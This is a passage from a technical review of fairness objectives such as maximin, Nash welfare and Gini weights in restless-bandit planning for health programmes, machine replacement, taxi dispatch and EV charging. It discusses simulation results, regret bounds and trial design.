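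The transition probabilities explain why the extra budget helped so little under maximin. The first 20 actions, split 7 / 10 / 3 among A, B and C, are enough to lift all three above the 40% level of D and E, so every action beyond the twentieth goes to a group it cannot improve. The next table gives the average number of arms in the good state, calculated from the same probabilities. Its last column uses the repaired water-filling procedure, in which the planner stops allocating actions to a group that the remaining budget cannot raise.

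| Actions per round | Total reward | Maximin, plain water-filling | Maximin, repaired water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.7 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| 33 | 55.5 | 42.8 | 55.0 |

With 33 actions, plain water-filling wastes 13 and falls 23% short of the highest total. The repaired procedure gives 12 actions to A, 17 to B and 4 to C, which brings all three groups above 65% and falls only about 1% short. Most of the loss in this simulation therefore comes from the algorithm, not from maximin's priority for the worst-off. The repair works here only because D and E gain nothing.

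The twentyfold improvement in equality should also be interpreted cautiously, because a ratio of two Gini indices becomes unstable when one of them is close to zero. In the long-run calculation with 20 actions, the index is 0.24 under total reward and 0.07 under maximin, a ratio of about four. Wasting one of group C's actions each round would more than double that ratio, although nobody would be better off. Killian and colleagues summarise the improvement across their three simulations as three- to fivefold.

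### Mothers and diabetes patients

The telehealth simulation has 200 mothers and 60 calls per week. At any time, each mother is self-motivated (1 point), persuadable (half a point) or a "lost cause" (0 points). A call affects only persuadable mothers, who then become self-motivated with probability 75% in the most responsive group, 40% in the next and 25% in the least responsive. Killian and colleagues ran three versions, each with a different group making up 60% of the mothers. Compared with the total-reward policy, the maximin and Nash welfare policies lost at most 15% of the total reward and were two to four times as equal.

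The loss may be modest partly because the mothers who gain most from calls also decline fastest without them, so a planner has reason to call them under both objectives. Without a call, a persuadable mother in the most responsive group becomes a lost cause with probability 75%, compared with 60% in the other two groups.

In the diabetes simulation, 300 patients share 75 interventions per month. The maximin policy was 1.5 times as equal as the total-reward policy when the reward depended only on blood sugar, and 2.5 times as equal when engagement and blood sugar counted equally. In each case, both policies produced virtually the same total reward.

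The same team ran a more detailed version in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (*JMIR Diabetes*, 2024). The simulated programmes run for 18 months and have 150, 300 or 600 patients, divided into six groups by age and sex. A fifth of the patients join in each of the first five months, and the researchers record each patient's health 12 months after joining. They used 50 random seeds. They added two rules that resemble current practice. One picks patients with high blood sugar at random, and the other picks those who have waited longest since their last intervention.

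With 300 patients and 30 interventions per month, maximin made outcomes nearly four times as equal as the total-reward policy did, but slightly fewer patients reached a healthy level. The gain in equality was larger when the planner aimed only at engagement. Both equitable policies also did better than current practice on health. The two simple rules raised the number of healthy patients by roughly 5%, and the planned policies raised it by about twice as much.

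Maximin's disadvantage looks larger when measured in interventions. To have 200 of the 300 patients at a healthy level after a year, the programme needs about 30 interventions per month under total reward or Nash welfare, about 45 under maximin, and up to 100 under the simple rules.

The same policy can show a slight loss in health and a 50% increase in interventions because many patients recover without help. At the model's average rates, nearly 60% of patients, or about 175 out of 300, would reach a healthy level within a year without intervention. The programme adds only about 25 patients to reach its target of 200, so using its interventions much better or worse barely changes the total. The researchers also varied the rates from patient to patient, which probably lowers the number who would recover without help, but most of the 200 would still have done so.

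To see how badly maximin could do, the team built another case in which interventions barely work for one of the six groups. The maximin planner concentrated the budget on that group, and the other five groups did worse. Nash welfare produced as many healthy patients as the total-reward policy, and its outcomes were more equal than those of every other policy except maximin. Maximin's greater equality is of little value here because it came largely from making five groups worse off, with hardly any gain for the sixth.

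### What the diabetes results assume

The researchers took the background changes in blood sugar from the claims of privately insured Americans, leaving out anyone with hypertension, depression, heart failure or cancer. They took dropout rates from a diabetes prevention programme that met mostly in person. There were no public data on digital programmes, so they assumed how far interventions reduce dropout and how much a response improves a patient's chance of reaching a healthy level, and they made that improvement larger for older patients. They also assumed that a patient who is already engaged responds to the next intervention 99% of the time, and that other patients respond about 75% of the time on average, with differences between groups copied from the dropout data.

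The age-related increases matter most for the results on equality. In Killian and colleagues' listed parameters, the monthly chance of reaching a healthy level without a response ranges only from 6.9% to 8.5% across the six groups. With a response, it ranges from 8.7% to 14.8%. Much of the inequality that maximin reduces therefore comes from increases that the researchers put into the model. They chose the increases to fit one published study of a digital diabetes programme, and made them vary with age because dropout rates did. If younger patients respond as well as older ones, a planner maximising total reward would have less reason to neglect them, and maximin would have less inequality to reduce.

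The model also treats blood sugar as either healthy or unhealthy and ignores other illnesses, which are common in people with diabetes. The researchers describe their numbers as "merely illustrative". Verily Life Sciences and Google Health sponsored the 2024 study, and all its authors were employees or student researchers at Verily or Google.

### Planning when responses are unknown

Killian and colleagues assume that the planner knows every arm's transition probabilities. A real programme has to estimate them, and an estimate can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a small group. In the five-group case, arms in group C are in the good state 5% of the time without help. If a model estimated this figure at 45%, the error averaged over all arms would be 2 percentage points, because C has 5 of the 100 arms. But C would then appear better off than D and E, and a maximin planner would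 give it nothing.

Niclas, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, combine prediction and fair planning. Planners usually fit a model to past data and then plan from its predictions. In *decision-focused learning*, they instead train the model to lead to good decisions, even if some of the predictions become less accurate. Niclas and colleagues add a new method for dividing the budget between groups. They report large gains in equity without a loss of total reward, on both synthetic and public health data.

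A planner without past data has to learn while allocating. Pardeshi and colleagues study this in a simpler setting. In each round, k identical resources are available for n people, and a person who receives one gets a random benefit whose average is fixed but unknown. Their algorithm works for a wide class of objectives that includes total reward, Nash welfare, generalised Gini weights and maximin:

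1. Give everyone a resource at least once.
2. For each person, calculate an upper estimate, which is the highest average benefit that is still plausible given the results so far.
3. Find the chances of receiving a resource that would be best if every upper estimate were correct.
4. Draw k people with exactly those chances, record their benefits and return to step 2.

Under maximin, each person's chance in step 3 is inversely proportional to their upper estimate, up to a limit of 1. Suppose two people compete for one resource, with true averages of 0.8 and 0.4. The best chances are one third and two thirds, which give each person an expected benefit of 0.267. If the upper estimates are still 1.0 and 0.8, the planner uses chances of 0.44 and 0.56. The second person's expected benefit is then 0.222, so the minimum is about 0.04 below the best possible in that round.

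The second person's estimate is more inflated, so they get less than a fully informed planner would give them. Most learning algorithms of this kind favour options with uncertain estimates to learn more about them. A maximin planner gives such options less, but it still collects data on everyone because leaving anyone without a chance would reduce the minimum to zero.

Adding up the shortfalls over T rounds gives the *regret*. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the regret under maximin grows no faster than

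n + √(nkT)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. They also show that no algorithm can do much better across the whole class of objectives. But that limit comes from known results on total reward, so maximin itself may be easier to learn.

The experiments simulated 50 people and used five random seeds. Between 1,000 and 256,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the square root of T, consistent with the proof. For the power-mean family, this test used an exponent equivalent to α = 3 in the alpha-fairness formula, not maximin. A separate experiment over 10,000 rounds did include maximin, and regret rose with the number of resources up to about 20, then fell sharply. Once the person with the lowest average benefit receives a resource in every round, nothing can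 raise the minimum further, and mistakes about other people no longer affect regret.

These guarantees are of little use to a short programme. Regret cannot exceed T if benefits are at most 1, and with 50 people and 5 resources per round, √(nkT) is larger than T until round 250, which is almost 21 years for a programme that decides once a month. The model also compares individuals instead of groups and assumes that a person's average benefit never changes. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to restless bandits if someone can construct reliable ranges for benefits that depend on a person's changing state.

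### When everyone is alike

Planning for fairness is much easier if the arms are interchangeable. Tu and colleagues prove that a total-reward policy that ignores the arms' labels can then also be used for a generalised Gini objective. The theorem applies only if every arm has the same states, transition probabilities and rewards, and acting on any arm uses the same amount of budget. Arms may start in different states, as long as swapping their labels leaves the probabilities of those starting states unchanged.

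They tested policies on machines that wear out. The planner can replace a limited number per round, and both replacements and worn machines cost money. In the score, the lowest machine value counts twice as much as the next lowest, which counts twice as much as the one after it, and so on. Higher scores are better, and 20 is the maximum. These are the results for one of their two cost structures:

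| Policy | 2 machines | 5 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 14.19 | 13.77 |
| Learned by trial and error | 14.11 | 13.28 |
| Whittle index, for total reward | 14.07 | 12.47 |
| Each machine in turn | 10.05 | 11.87 |
| Random choice | 9.67 | 8.95 |
| Machine in the worst condition first | 5.84 | 10.01 |

The Whittle policy came within 1% of the optimum with two machines and within 10% with five. With the other cost structure, it stayed within about 0.3% of the optimum. The learned policy came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through repeated simulated attempts. The network's inputs are the proportion of machines in each condition and the ratio of the budget to the number of machines, so the same network can handle any number of machines.

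With two machines, replacing the one in worse condition scored lower than choosing at random, probably because this rule pays for replacements that are not worth their cost. The rule resembles maximin planning, but maximin reward compares expected totals over the whole horizon, and helping whoever is worst off today may not raise the lowest total.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theorem to a central platform that serves many identical participants. The platform has its own state and decisions, such as the queue of waiting customers and the prices it sets. The objective adds the platform's reward to a fairness measure of the participants' values. The result covers any measure with these properties:

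- It never falls when a participant gains.
- Averaging two sets of outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores.
- It does not depend on who gets which outcome.
- It equals c when every participant has the value c.

The lowest value has all four properties, so the theorem applies to maximin. If the participants are identical and the policy ignores their labels, maximising the platform's reward plus the average participant value also maximises the platform's reward plus the lowest.

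They applied the method to simulated taxis in 15 zones of New York, using city trip records to set demand. The score combined platform revenue with a Gini-weighted average of drivers' earnings. Their learned policy scored 421 with 60 taxis and 602 with 300. It scored 19 to 26% higher than a planner that optimised each three-minute step separately. A dispatcher that gave priority to the lowest-earning drivers scored only 260 and 318, partly because it kept prices fixed at a high level while the learned policy could adjust them.

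A plan for identical participants sets how many taxis go where, but someone still has to assign each trip to a particular driver. In a smaller network of four zones, the researchers compared random assignment with always taking drivers from the top of a fixed list. Average results were similar, but the Gini-weighted score was clearly lower with the fixed list. Health programmes could have the same problem if they broke ties between similar patients by record number, because the same people would lose every time.

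The theorem can justify a total-reward policy within a group of similar patients or across groups with the same make-up. A planner cannot use these results to decide how to divide monitors between quick and slow responders, because those groups are not interchangeable. Tu and colleagues say the next problem is handling several distinct types of participant, including how to balance welfare between them.

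### Correcting for results as they arrive

Another way to handle groups that differ is to watch their results and give extra priority to any group that falls behind. Sharma and Meshram use this method to guarantee each class of jobs a minimum completion rate, which is a floor and not a maximin objective. They update a running deficit for each class after every round:

new deficit = max(0, old deficit + α × (η × arrivals − completions))

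Here η is the target completion rate and α is a small step size. The planner adds the deficit to the Whittle index of every job in the class that can still finish on time, then serves the jobs with the highest totals.

In the main example, cars arrive at a station with 50 parking spaces and between 5 and 30 chargers. Most cars need 2 to 6 rounds of charging and have plenty of time. The other 30% need 6 to 13 rounds and have only 1 to 5 rounds to spare. Every car with at least one round to spare has the same index, 0.8, so even a tiny deficit moves the disadvantaged class ahead among those cars. A car with no time to spare has an index of up to 2.3, so one from the other class still comes first unless the deficit has become large.

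Sharma and Meshram set a target of 50% for the disadvantaged class and simulated 5,000 rounds. Their method consistently completed more of that class's jobs than a rule that reserved 30% of the chargers for it. In a second example with 80 spaces, the operator earned less profit than under a policy that ignored fairness. The difference was greatest with 20 to 25 chargers and disappeared by 50, which was enough for both classes.

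This method doesn't require the planner to forecast each group's value, which could help a programme with poor data. But a class gets extra priority only after it has fallen behind. If its target is out of reach, its deficit keeps growing, and eventually any of its jobs that can still finish will outrank every job from the other classes.

### Field evidence

All these results come from simulations or existing data. The 2024 diabetes study calls for tests in real programmes. The closest field evidence comes from the trials of calls to mothers in India. They give some support to planning with Whittle indices, but they do not test maximin reward because the planners aimed for total engagement.

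A trial of maximin would have to be large, because its main result is the outcome of a single group. Suppose the worst-off group is the smallest of the six diabetes groups, with an eighth of the patients, and maximin raises the share of its patients who reach a healthy level from 60% to 70%. Researchers would need about 350 patients from that group under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If they recruit from all six groups in proportion to their size, they would need about 2,800 patients per policy. Each policy would also need its own budget, because patients who share a budget affect one another's chances of getting help.

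Before the trial starts, the researchers should also name the group they expect to be worst off. If they instead compared whichever group scored lowest under each policy after the trial, chance variation in small groups would lower both results and could hide a real difference between the policies.
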